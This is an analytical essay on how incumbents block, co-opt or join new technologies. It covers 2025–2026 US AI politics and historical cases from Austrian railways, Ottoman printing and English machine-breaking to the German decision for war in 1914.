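IBM is the best-documented case of a company in which employees who stood to lose from a new technology got their way. It set the standard for personal computers but eventually left the business, partly because of conflict with the staff who sold its large computers. Blockbuster, by contrast, invested too early, offering video over the internet in the early 2000s before enough homes had fast connections. The model could explain this kind of investment, but nobody has studied Blockbuster's internal politics closely enough to know whether it does.

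Governments have internal divisions too. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders for *AI and International Security* (2026). The leaders often said the decisive question was whether armed forces and other institutions could put AI to use. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an army that can't absorb AI to a person with a wired jaw at a feast. The paper comes from OpenAI, which sells AI to governments and would gain if they adopted it faster. But if Danzig is right, a state could own the best AI in the world and get little power from it for years.

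### What incumbents did about AI in 2025 and 2026

An incumbent can block AI, take control of it, or join its developers by supporting or using the technology while leaving them in control. Nearly all of the following evidence comes from the United States, where the federal government mostly joined the developers and local voters did most of the blocking. There were several attempts to take control, but few had much legal force. This evidence covers less than two years, and the Democrats' victory in the congressional elections of November 2026 could soon change federal policy.

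The government's main agreement with the industry is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed in September 2026. It calls for outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on AI models. But according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, signing was voluntary and the accord seems to have no legal force.

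Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy and deal with the companies. He didn't say in the announcement what authority the force would have. He also ruled out federal regulation, although some industry leaders had asked for it.

The Justice Department set up its own task force in November to protect American AI from foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force protects the companies' technology without giving the government control of it.

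The administration also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to create a unit whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled.

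Congress was less willing to help. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

#### Attempts to take control

The clearest attempt to take control came early in 2026, when the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors, and Anthropic sued.

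Meanwhile OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the department, which it said kept similar limits. The dispute supports the view that governments want to use AI on their own terms. It also suggests that one company's refusal is a weak check if the government can turn to a competitor.

In November Trump intervened at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive during a scandal, and the board said it did not intend to bring him back. It reversed its decision within a week, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The episode shows how much informal influence a president can have over a company that the government doesn't own. It is weak evidence that Trump wanted to control AI itself, because Huang had cultivated a close relationship with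 him, and Trump may simply have wanted an ally back in the job.

Some laboratories support laws that would give governments modest powers over them. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law's heaviest duties fall on those developers, so Anthropic is unlikely to have endorsed it to burden smaller competitors.

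A stronger reason for suspicion is that a weak national law could replace stricter state ones. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would originally have barred states from setting their own rules for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive.

Unions and professional bodies have also sought control over how others use AI. In 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, with support from the state's association of social workers, but allowed therapists to use AI for administrative work. Video-game performers ended a long strike the same year with a contract that requires employers to get their consent before making digital copies of them. Both groups protected their members' work and accepted some use of AI, though two cases are too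 few to show how common such bargains are.

#### Blocking by voters

Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres in November 2026 and supported new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of these apply only to large projects, often those that need more than 25 megawatts, or only for a limited time. A few are stricter. In two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, more than three-quarters of voters approved bans on data centres, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

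These votes are strong evidence that blocking data centres locally is popular, but weaker evidence of opposition to AI itself, because many voters were worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Limits on new data centres could even help some incumbents, since owners of existing ones will face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents.

National efforts to block AI development have made little progress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to pause the training of models that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations until the government has a system for reviewing their safety. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Both bills are still in committee, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026).

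#### Political spending

People in the AI industry paid for campaigns on both sides of AI regulation. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First, which wants stricter rules, received $1 million from Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a related nonprofit but barred it from spending the money on elections.

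Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many of them ran in safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence.

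The two groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Sledge found from campaign records that they spent $21.3 million on the race. Many OpenAI employees objected to Leading the Future's part in it, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. By late October, the networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into competitive general-election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

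Money didn't reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, which gives other politicians a reason to support such regulations too. But opponents of regulation need less influence than its supporters, because a federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and escape a presidential veto.

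## When rulers and interest groups block a technology

Existing powers disagreed about earlier technologies, as they have about AI. Nineteenth-century American governments subsidised railways heavily, but the Austrian emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway because he feared it would bring revolution into the country.

Economists have two main explanations for these differences. Some argue that incumbents resist a technology when it threatens their power, and others that they resist when it threatens their income. Resistance is likely to be more dangerous when power is at stake, because rulers, unlike most people who lose income, have armies.

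### Why a ruler might refuse to get richer

Acemoglu and Robinson think a ruler may block an innovation because it could make him easier to replace, and they suggest several ways this could happen. They think this political replacement effect can outweigh his reasons to want growth, which should raise his tax revenue and make his subjects less inclined to replace him.

An innovation can enrich his rivals. Nineteenth-century factory owners used their new wealth to gain political influence, often at the expense of landowners.

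Industry can also make unrest harder to predict. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 soldiers and ten provinces, only two of which are likely to rebel. He can station 5,000 soldiers in each of those two. But if industry creates grievances in places he can't foresee, he has to spread his army over all ten provinces, with 1,000 soldiers in each.

A ruler's talents may matter too. A ruler has usually stayed in power because he suits the society he governs, and someone who is good at managing landowners may be bad at managing a city full of factory workers.

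In a simplified example with invented numbers, office is worth 100 to a ruler, and an innovation would bring him 10. If he is secure, the innovation might reduce his chance of staying in office from 99% to 97%. His expected loss is 2, so he adopts it. If he is under threat, it might reduce his chance from 90% to 60%. His expected loss is then 30, so he blocks it, even if the country would gain far more than he would lose.

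The value of office also affects the decision. If office were worth only 30 to the threatened ruler, he would lose 9 from the innovation and would adopt it. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps to explain why Russian and Austrian aristocrats were so hostile to industry. They earned large incomes from peasants who owed them labour, and a new government could easily have confiscated their land. The American constitution, by contrast, limited what anyone could gain from holding office. An educated workforce also makes blocking less likely, because it increases what a ruler can gain from industry.

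### Competition and security

The full model includes political competition. If an innovation multiplies output by α, the ruler adopts it when

α × (chance of staying in power if he adopts) ≥ (chance of staying in power if he refuses).

The table applies this rule to an innovation that raises output by 10% and halves the ruler's advantage over his challengers. Refusing is also risky, because citizens know that a new ruler would adopt the innovation. The values are scaled so that certain survival with the old technology equals 1.

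| Ruler's advantage over challengers | Chance of staying if he adopts | Chance of staying if he refuses | Value of adopting | Value of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopts |
| Small | 60% | 60% | 0.66 | 0.60 | Adopts |
| Large | 80% | 100% | 0.88 | 1.00 | Blocks |
| Overwhelming | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopts |

Rulers are most likely to block a technology when they face too little competition to lose power for refusing it, but could still lose power after adopting it. A ruler with no advantage over rivals has to innovate to stay in power, while one with an overwhelming advantage can innovate without risking his position. More competition can therefore make a very secure ruler more hostile to innovation, unless it becomes strong enough to force him to accept it.

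Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain who industrialised first. American politicians had to compete for votes. Britain's aristocrats were secure because the House of Lords protected their interests until the early twentieth century. They gave up power slowly, through the Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884, and many of them also had money in trade. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary were strong enough to block industry, but they did not feel secure in power.

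This explanation is weak because nobody measured how secure these rulers were. China and the Ottoman Empire seem to contradict it, since their rulers seemed immensely powerful and still resisted change. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that these rulers were less secure than they looked. Rivals often deposed Ottoman sultans and beheaded some of them, and China's Manchu emperors were foreign conquerors who feared disorder. This may be true, but if the sultans had industrialised early, Acemoglu and Robinson could have used the same theory to explain it, by pointing to the sultans' absolute power. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why a ruler might block a technology than for predicting which rulers will.

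### How foreign rivals change the decision

A foreign threat can make refusal dangerous. Suppose that, in the simplified example, refusing would also lower the threatened ruler's chance of survival by 25 percentage points, because a better-armed neighbour might defeat him. His chance is then 65% if he refuses and 60% if he adopts. He loses only 5 by adopting and gains 10, so he accepts the innovation.

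Japan is the clearest example. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed from 1603, had banned almost all overseas trade. Britain's defeat of China in 1842 and the arrival of an American fleet in Tokyo Bay in 1853 convinced Japan's elite that the country had to modernise. The new government of 1868 industrialised quickly while keeping tight political control. It worked closely with a few wealthy business families and adopted a constitution modelled on Prussia's, which appeared representative but kept a small group in charge.

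A foreign threat may not be enough to stop rulers from blocking a technology. China had suffered the defeat that frightened Japan, and its officials promoted some modern industry, but the government still confined foreign businesses to a few ports and kept them out of mining and railway construction. Acemoglu and Robinson cite research attributing the slow transfer of technology to the old regime, which remained strong until 1895.

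When a foreign threat overcomes domestic resistance to a technology, it can start an arms race. A ruler who fears defeat has most reason to adopt what would help him win a war, such as railways to move troops and factories to make guns. A neighbouring ruler who had refused to industrialise then faces a stronger enemy and has to reconsider. Two rulers who would both prefer to keep industry out of their countries can thus both end up building it, along with the weapons it produces. Japan modernised to defend itself, but went on to defeat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Domestic opposition is therefore least likely to hold back a technology that affects the balance of power between states.

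### Explanations based on lost income

Other economists emphasise the income that incumbents would lose. Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a machine would cost 1,000 weavers £100 each and save a million customers £1 each. The customers would gain ten times what the weavers would lose, but no customer has much reason to campaign for £1. Olson thought that stable countries accumulate groups like the weavers, and war or revolution can destroy those groups. He used this to explain why Germany and Japan grew so quickly after 1945.

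Joel Mokyr's *The Lever of Riches* (1990) applies a similar argument to the history of invention. New methods make old skills and equipment less valuable, so their owners have a reason to resist, and progress depends partly on whether they can persuade the authorities to help them. Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott, in *Barriers to Riches* (2000), use this argument to explain why poor countries don't adopt better methods already available elsewhere. In their account, governments protect groups of workers and firms that have a monopoly over existing methods.

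Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a group powerful enough to block a technology could instead accept it and take a share of the gains. If the group expects to keep its political power, as Britain's landowners did, losing income from the old technology is no reason to resist.

This objection is strong when the incumbent is a ruler, who can tax the new industry. It is weaker when the incumbent is a guild or union, which may be able to keep a machine out of a workshop but can't tax its owner. Fear of losing power therefore better explains what emperors did, while fear of losing income better explains what craftsmen and labourers did.

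### Factories and railways in Austria and Russia

Francis I ruled Austria from 1792 to 1835. He and his officials feared that factories would create a class of workers who would spread the ideas of the French Revolution, so they opposed large businesses and tried to keep people on the land. Francis could block steam railways without violence because they needed his consent. He did allow a horse-drawn railway between Linz and Budweis, and Austria's first steam line opened two years after his death.

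His policy delayed industry but didn't prevent the revolution of 1848. The government then freed the peasants from their remaining feudal duties and began to promote industry. Acemoglu and Robinson treat this as evidence that politics had been holding the economy back. Some economic historians, including David Good, think Austrian industry was already growing well before 1848, which would mean the emperors' resistance had less effect.

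Tsar Nicholas I's finance minister, Count Kankrin, complained that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age". Russia opened a short line near St Petersburg in 1837 and a much longer one from there to Moscow in 1851, though Acemoglu and Robinson say it built only one railway during Nicholas's reign (1825–1855). Nicholas approved the Moscow line despite his ministers' objections, partly because it could carry troops. He was therefore less hostile to railways than the theory suggests, although Russia still built very few.

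Defeat in the Crimean War in 1856 persuaded his successor, Alexander II, that Russia's backwardness was dangerous. Alexander built railways, reformed the courts and freed the serfs, and industry grew rapidly. A wave of strikes followed in 1902 and 1903, and then a revolution in 1905. The old regime had been right that industry would threaten it. Its resistance had delayed that threat but had also left Russia weaker in a war with Britain and France.

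### Whether the Ottoman sultans banned printing

Printing spread rapidly through Europe after about 1450, but the Ottoman government did not authorise a press for Turkish books in Arabic script until 1727. Many historians have blamed a ban that Sultan Bayezid II supposedly issued in 1485 and Selim I renewed in 1515.

Ottoman sultans may never have banned printing. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to a rumour that began in Europe. Other writers had mentioned four bans, but according to Blair (2023), a historian who taught Schwartz, she could find only two decrees on printing among them, and both supported the trade. In 1588 Murad III ordered his subjects not to obstruct European merchants who sold Arabic books. *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople* (Leber, 2025) identifies two of these merchants as the Bandini brothers from Italy. In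 1727 Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to open a press in Istanbul.

The earliest known source for the claim that the Ottomans banned printing is a 1584 French book by André Thevet, an unreliable traveller who knew no Arabic and gave no evidence. A century later Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner of war, denied that the Turks prohibited printing. Blair explains that the story survived because Europeans liked its suggestion that the East was backward, and because some Ottoman historians used it to argue that a modern country should limit the influence of religion.

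But a government can discourage a technology without banning it. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) argues that the Ottoman sultans restricted printing because they depended on religious scholars to persuade people to accept their rule and pay taxes. Suppose a sultan collects 30% of an economy worth 100. If printing increased the economy to 110 but weakened the scholars so much that he could collect only 25%, his revenue would fall from 30 to 27.5. But guns made taxes easier to collect, which would explain why the Ottomans adopted them quickly. European rulers had already found other ways to justify their power, so they had less reason to obstruct the press. The scribes' guild of Paris delayed the press there by only 20 years.

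This theory combines a ruler's fear of losing power with an interest group's fear of losing its position. But Coşgel and colleagues wrote before Schwartz's article, and they take for granted much of the regulation that she questions. The best evidence for their theory is that the religious ruling accompanying the licence of 1727 excluded books on Islamic law, theology, the interpretation of the Quran and the sayings of the Prophet.

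It is less clear that scholars opposed printing itself. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, shows that they helped run the press from the beginning. Three judges checked the accuracy of Müteferrika's books, and the people who revived his business after he died in 1747 were mostly senior scholars. Calligraphers designed pages that would appeal to readers of manuscripts. The tension Başaran does find usually arose because local people wanted a larger role in the press and resented the foreigners it employed. Her evidence comes from after 1727, so it can't show what scholars thought of printing in 1500.

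A ban was probably not the main obstacle to printing in the Ottoman Empire, because printing spread slowly even after the sultan allowed it. In his decree, he listed as many as ten benefits of printing and said he expected books to become numerous. But according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire began in earnest only in the nineteenth century. Weak demand is one possible reason for the delay. Another is that the licence excluded many of the religious books that educated people would have bought.

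The printing press caused little violence. Rebels overthrew the Ottoman sultan Ahmed III in 1730, three years after he had licensed it, yet Müteferrika continued to print. This suggests that opposition to the press was weak by then. The Ottoman case is therefore reasonable evidence that an established profession may accept a technology if it can control how others use it, but poor evidence that rulers ban technologies they fear.

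### Machine-breaking in England

The Luddites were textile workers who destroyed machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816. Those in Nottinghamshire had used knitting frames for generations, and they attacked employers who used the frames to make cheap, poor-quality stockings or who hired untrained workers. In Yorkshire, the skilled men who finished woollen cloth attacked machines that could replace them.

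The Yorkshire workers had first asked Parliament to enforce old statutes that restricted machinery, but Parliament repealed them in 1809. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected areas. Luddites murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall, and defenders of another mill killed two of its attackers. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. Some Nottinghamshire knitters won higher wages for a time, but machines eventually eliminated the Yorkshire workers' trade.

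The Captain Swing riots, named after an imaginary leader whose name was signed on threatening letters, provide better evidence because economists have measured how much threshing machines contributed to them. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of farm labourers' winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and women and boys could operate it. Riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents by 1832, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

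Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate the machines. In a sample of 9,674 parishes, the chance of a riot was 13.6% in those without a recorded machine and 26.1% in those with one.

This difference could be misleading. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect. Something else, such as poverty, might have affected both machine use and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which grew badly in Britain's heavy clay soils. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. The two kinds of parish had similar levels of unrest before 1830, so the machines probably caused any difference in riots afterwards.

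With this method, each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, whereas a simple comparison gives about 0.4. One reason for the gap is that the records miss most machines, so each recorded machine stands for several others. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had placed advertisements mentioning one.

The larger estimate still looks too high as an average for the whole country. The sample contains about 600 recorded machines, which at 6.5 riots each would have caused about 3,900 riots, but only about 3,000 took place in these parishes. The estimate also has a wide margin of error. The evidence that machines caused riots is convincing, but the exact share of riots they caused is uncertain.

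Threshing machines caused less unrest where labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more common land, because labourers there could no longer keep animals on it. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because they rest on simple comparisons. The results support explanations of resistance based on lost income, since the machines threatened labourers' wages and labourers had no political power to lose.

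The army suppressed the riots, and courts sentenced 252 people to death, but the authorities executed only 19. Even so, an earlier version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that new technology and patents spread more slowly in the riot areas for decades. This is weak evidence, because the published article leaves the claim out. Other research suggests that fear of further unrest helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote.

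### When the new technology is a weapon

Labourers and craftsmen mainly attacked property. Resistance has killed far more people when it came from soldiers whom a new kind of army was about to replace.

The janissaries, an Ottoman infantry corps, had been among the first to use firearms, but by the late eighteenth century they opposed military change. Sultan Selim III, who feared Russia, began to build a modern army and reform taxes in 1792. In 1807 the janissaries joined religious leaders and other powerful groups to depose him, with the approval of the chief religious authority. Mahmud II tried again in 1826, after more defeats abroad. When the janissaries revolted, his artillery shelled their barracks and his troops killed thousands of them. Foreign threats made the sultans want to modernise, but domestic resistance delayed reform by a generation.

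Japan seems to offer a more peaceful example. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that the Tokugawa government and the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, then deliberately returned to the sword. The government brought gunmakers under its control from 1607 and gradually ordered fewer guns. Perrin thought that the samurai disliked guns because a peasant could use one to kill a trained swordsman, and that Japan could do without guns because it was hard to invade.

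Critics reply that Japan never gave up guns. Regional lords kept them in their armouries, and the historian David Howell has shown that farmers owned many, mostly to protect their crops from animals. Production fell mainly because Japan was at peace for more than two centuries. The critics have the stronger case, since a government that licenses gunmakers and keeps its own guns is controlling guns rather than abandoning them. At most, Perrin's example shows that a government with no dangerous neighbours could let a weapon stagnate, as Japan did until American warships arrived.

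The samurai lost their position to a modern army soon afterwards. In 1873 the government began conscripting commoners and arming them with rifles. In 1876 it banned most samurai from carrying swords and replaced their stipends with bonds. In January 1877 it tried to remove ammunition from the former domain of Satsuma, where many samurai were hostile to the government. Young samurai raided the arsenals, and Saigō Takamori, a former leader of the new government, soon took command of a rebellion. The government's conscripts needed about eight months to defeat him, and more than 10,000 people died.

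The rebels were fighting a government that no longer needed hereditary warriors. They did not oppose modern weapons, since they used rifles and artillery themselves. As in the two-period model, a declining group fought while it still had the means. The government's attempt to weaken Satsuma peacefully by removing ammunition gave the samurai a reason to act at once, because they would have been easier to defeat without it.

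Both conflicts killed thousands of people, but neither spread into a war between states or threatened the survival of the country. They suggest that displacing armed incumbents is more dangerous than displacing workers. Neither case shows what would happen if the incumbents controlled nuclear weapons.

### Technologies that left no record

Histories of resistance mostly describe technologies that eventually succeeded, because successful blocking leaves few records. If an official refuses a permit and the inventor gives up, historians have no sales figures or riots to study, and perhaps no surviving machine. They may therefore underestimate how often incumbents win. They may also overestimate how violent resistance is, since quiet refusals attract less attention than rebellions.

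Even the detailed data on the Swing riots don't distinguish a farmer who didn't buy a threshing machine because he feared his labourers from a farmer who had no use for one. In the mid-nineteenth century, the writer James Caird described an Oxfordshire farmer with so many labourers to employ that he had them dig his fields with spades instead of using a plough. Without Caird's account, nobody would know why the farmer left his plough idle.

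The opposite mistake is also possible. The story of the Ottoman printing ban shows that a dramatic tale of blocking can survive for centuries without evidence. Real cases also disappear from the record, so a count of known cases can't show how often incumbents succeed in blocking a technology. Comparisons like Caprettini and Voth's are more reliable because they include thousands of places where nothing happened.

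## Threatened elites and the coming of war in 1914

Some historians think threatened elites helped start the war in 1914, which killed about ten million soldiers and brought down four empires. If so, they did much more damage than the janissaries or the samurai had.

On 28 June 1914 a young Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if Russia came to Serbia's aid. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, Russia mobilised its whole army two days later, and by 4 August Germany, France and Britain were at war too.

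Some historians argue that Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary in 1914 because German aristocrats hoped a war would save their position in an industrial society. Others argue that German leaders feared Russia's growth and preferred to fight before Russia became too strong.

### Old elites in an industrial society

In *The Persistence of the Old Regime* (1981), the historian Arno Mayer argued that the First World War came from an old order fighting to prolong its life, not from the rise of industrial capitalism. He thought Europe in 1914 was less modern than people now assume. In most countries more people worked on the land than in factories. Nobles still dominated royal courts, upper houses of parliament and the senior ranks of armies, and rich industrialists often bought estates and sought titles instead of challenging the nobility. Mayer argued that as industry and democracy advanced,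 these elites became more reactionary and more willing to risk war. According to *Arno J. Mayer as Historian*, he thought the elites drew popular support from the "losers", people who felt threatened by change and resented it.

The German historian Fritz Fischer had already made a similar claim about Germany in *War of Illusions* (1969). He argued that its leaders wanted a successful imperialist policy to strengthen the ruling classes, and hoped a war would relieve social tensions. Hans-Ulrich Wehler developed the social side of this argument. He argued that Germany had modernised its economy but not its politics, and that its rulers used expansion abroad to divert pressure for reform at home, a strategy he called social imperialism.

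Germany's political tensions were real. Prussia, which covered most of the country, gave its richest taxpayers far more weight in elections to its own parliament. Men had an equal vote in elections to the national parliament, the Reichstag, and in 1912 more than a third of voters chose the Social Democrats, a party that officially wanted to replace capitalism. But ministers answered to the emperor, so winning elections didn't give the party control of the government. Historians who agreed with Wehler also pointed to a bargain among the elites, in which landowners got tariffs on imported grain and industrialists got orders for warships.

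Fischer's most famous evidence that the government chose war is a meeting in December 1912, later known as the War Council. Britain had just warned that it would not let Germany crush France, and Emperor Wilhelm II called in his military chiefs. Helmuth von Moltke, head of the army's General Staff, said he considered war "inevitable—the sooner, the better", according to *The War Council (December 1912)* in German History in Documents and Images. Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral who ran the navy office, wanted to wait 18 months. The navy was widening the Kiel Canal for its largest ships, and the emperor reopened it in June 1914, four days before the assassination.

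### Why few historians still accept the domestic explanation

The admiral whose diary records the meeting thought it had achieved almost nothing, though its timing looks suspicious. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wasn't there, but Fischer claimed that he then adopted a policy of war and wanted to prepare the nation for it psychologically. The historian Marc Trachtenberg checked this claim for the debate *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). In the memorandum that Fischer cites, Bethmann calls the army's and navy's proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first glance and forbids both services to stir up the press. Nearly all historians have abandoned the idea that the meeting decided on war, and in 1988 Fischer denied ever having claimed it.

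The elites also disagreed about war. The French historian Raymond Poidevin worked extensively in the German archives and found no document in which business leaders called for war. The industrialist Hugo Stinnes thought a few more years of peace would make Germany the economic master of Europe.

Some conservatives hoped that war would restore the old order. Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, said in June 1914 that they were wrong, because a world war would greatly strengthen the Social Democrats and might topple thrones. In Russia, Pyotr Durnovo, a former interior minister, warned the tsar that war with Germany would probably lead to revolution. Both men wanted to preserve the monarchy and saw that as a reason to avoid war. Fear of losing power at home can therefore make an elite either more aggressive or more cautious, and the fear alone is not enough to predict which.

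By the early 1990s few historians still explained German foreign policy through social imperialism. Mayer's description of society similarly doesn't establish his conclusion about the war. Kirkus Reviews thought his book portrayed pre-war Europe well but objected that this didn't prove the crisis he described, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books called it a work of interpretation rather than original research. Mayer was right that the nobility kept a great deal of power. In 1913, for example, nobles still made up about half of Prussia's generals and colonels, but we can't infer from their rank what they wanted in July 1914.

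### Russia's railways and the German war plan

Russia recovered quickly from its defeat by Japan in 1905. France lent it money on condition that it built railways towards the German border. In the summer of 1914 Russia adopted the Great Programme, which would enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% and give it more artillery by 1917.

The railways were especially alarming because Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and its war plan relied on Russia being slow. Under the Schlieffen Plan, most of the German army would try to defeat France in about six weeks while Russia was still assembling its troops. In 1914 Russia needed about a month to assemble them. The new lines and reforms were meant to cut this to about 18 days by 1917, and Germany would then have had to divide its army from the start.

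In the spring of 1914 Moltke told Gottlieb von Jagow, the head of the foreign office, that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but that in two or three years he would not know how to deal with them. *The First World War*, a history of Austria-Hungary's part in the conflict, says Moltke urged Jagow to seize any opportunity to start a war while Germany could still win. Jagow later recalled refusing. In 1918 Bethmann admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", and said that the army's warnings had strongly influenced German policy.

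This looks like the commitment problem in the two-period model. Russia could have promised in 1914 to leave Germany and Austria-Hungary alone, but nothing would have held it to that promise once its army was ready. The historian Stephen Schuker, writing in the same debate as Trachtenberg, objects that Germany had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile. But on Fearon's account, Germany had a reason to fight if it merely feared the terms it would have to accept in later disputes. Robert Jervis, who introduced the debate, thinks Germany's fears were not unreasonable.

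The model fits less well in other ways. Trachtenberg finds that governments gave remarkably little thought to the terms of a settlement, so the July crisis was hardly a case of careful bargaining that failed because nobody could trust a deal to last.

Moltke's own expectations are another difficulty. In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (Moltke, 1914), a memorandum of 29 July, he pressed for German mobilisation against Russia but also predicted a war that would "annihilate for decades the civilisation of almost all Europe". If he meant it, no likely shift in power could have made the war worthwhile for Germany. The historian Stig Förster finds the German leadership's behaviour hard to explain rationally, because the leaders neither prepared properly for a long war nor tried to avoid one. This suggests that the prospect of terrible destruction may not be enough to keep the peace.

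### A gamble on a small war

German generals had asked for preventive wars before. According to 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, Moltke's uncle, who had the same name and post, did so in 1875 and 1887. Schlieffen did so in 1905 and probably lost his job for it. The political leadership refused each time.

The refusal in 1905 is hard to reconcile with the preventive explanation, because Russia was then losing to Japan and Germany would have had a much better chance of winning than in 1914. One answer is that a government has most reason to attack when its advantage is about to disappear, and in 1905 few people expected Russia to recover so soon. Even so, the refusals mean that Moltke's wish for war can't explain 1914 by itself, because the emperor and the chancellor also had to accept the risk.

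Germany's leaders seem to have hoped for a smaller war. On 18 July 1914 Jagow wrote to the German ambassador in London that Russia was not ready to fight but would be in a few years. Fischer presented this letter as an argument for fighting Russia at once. Trachtenberg points out that Jagow instead concluded that Russia would want to stay out and that Austria-Hungary could deal with Serbia alone. Most historians now think Germany's leaders believed, at least early in the crisis, that they could keep the war local.

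Fear of decline could still have made that gamble attractive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values a diplomatic victory at 20 and a European war at −30, and thinks that supporting its ally has an even chance of leading to each. Supporting the ally is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = −5. If the government otherwise expects a secure future, which it values at 0, it should hold back. If it otherwise expects a decline, which it values at −15, it should take the risk, even though it would rather avoid war.

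Most historians accept that preventive thinking influenced German policy in roughly this way, but Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny that Bethmann was thinking in these terms. Dale Copeland, a political scientist, goes further than the majority and argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one.

The documentary evidence is inconclusive. Bethmann made his admission late in a war that had gone badly, when he had good reason to blame the generals. Much of the evidence about his thinking in July 1914 comes from the diary of his assistant, Kurt Riezler. Riezler's entries for that month are on loose sheets, unlike most of the diary, and he may have rewritten them later. Moltke's warnings are better documented, since several sources record them and some date from before the war.

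France and Russia had their own advocates of an early war. On 30 July Édouard de Castelnau, the second most senior officer in the French army, wrote that France would never find a better occasion strategically. A week later President Raymond Poincaré worried that Germany might accept an American offer of mediation, which would leave it as powerful as before. Trachtenberg concludes that if Germany's enemies shared its preventive motives, those motives don't justify putting the main blame on Germany. Copeland and Schuker reply that France and Russia mobilised because they thought war was only days away, and that preventive thinking there was largely confined to soldiers with little political power. Their argument fits most of the French and Russian evidence, but it fits Poincaré less well, because he was a civilian and led French policy.

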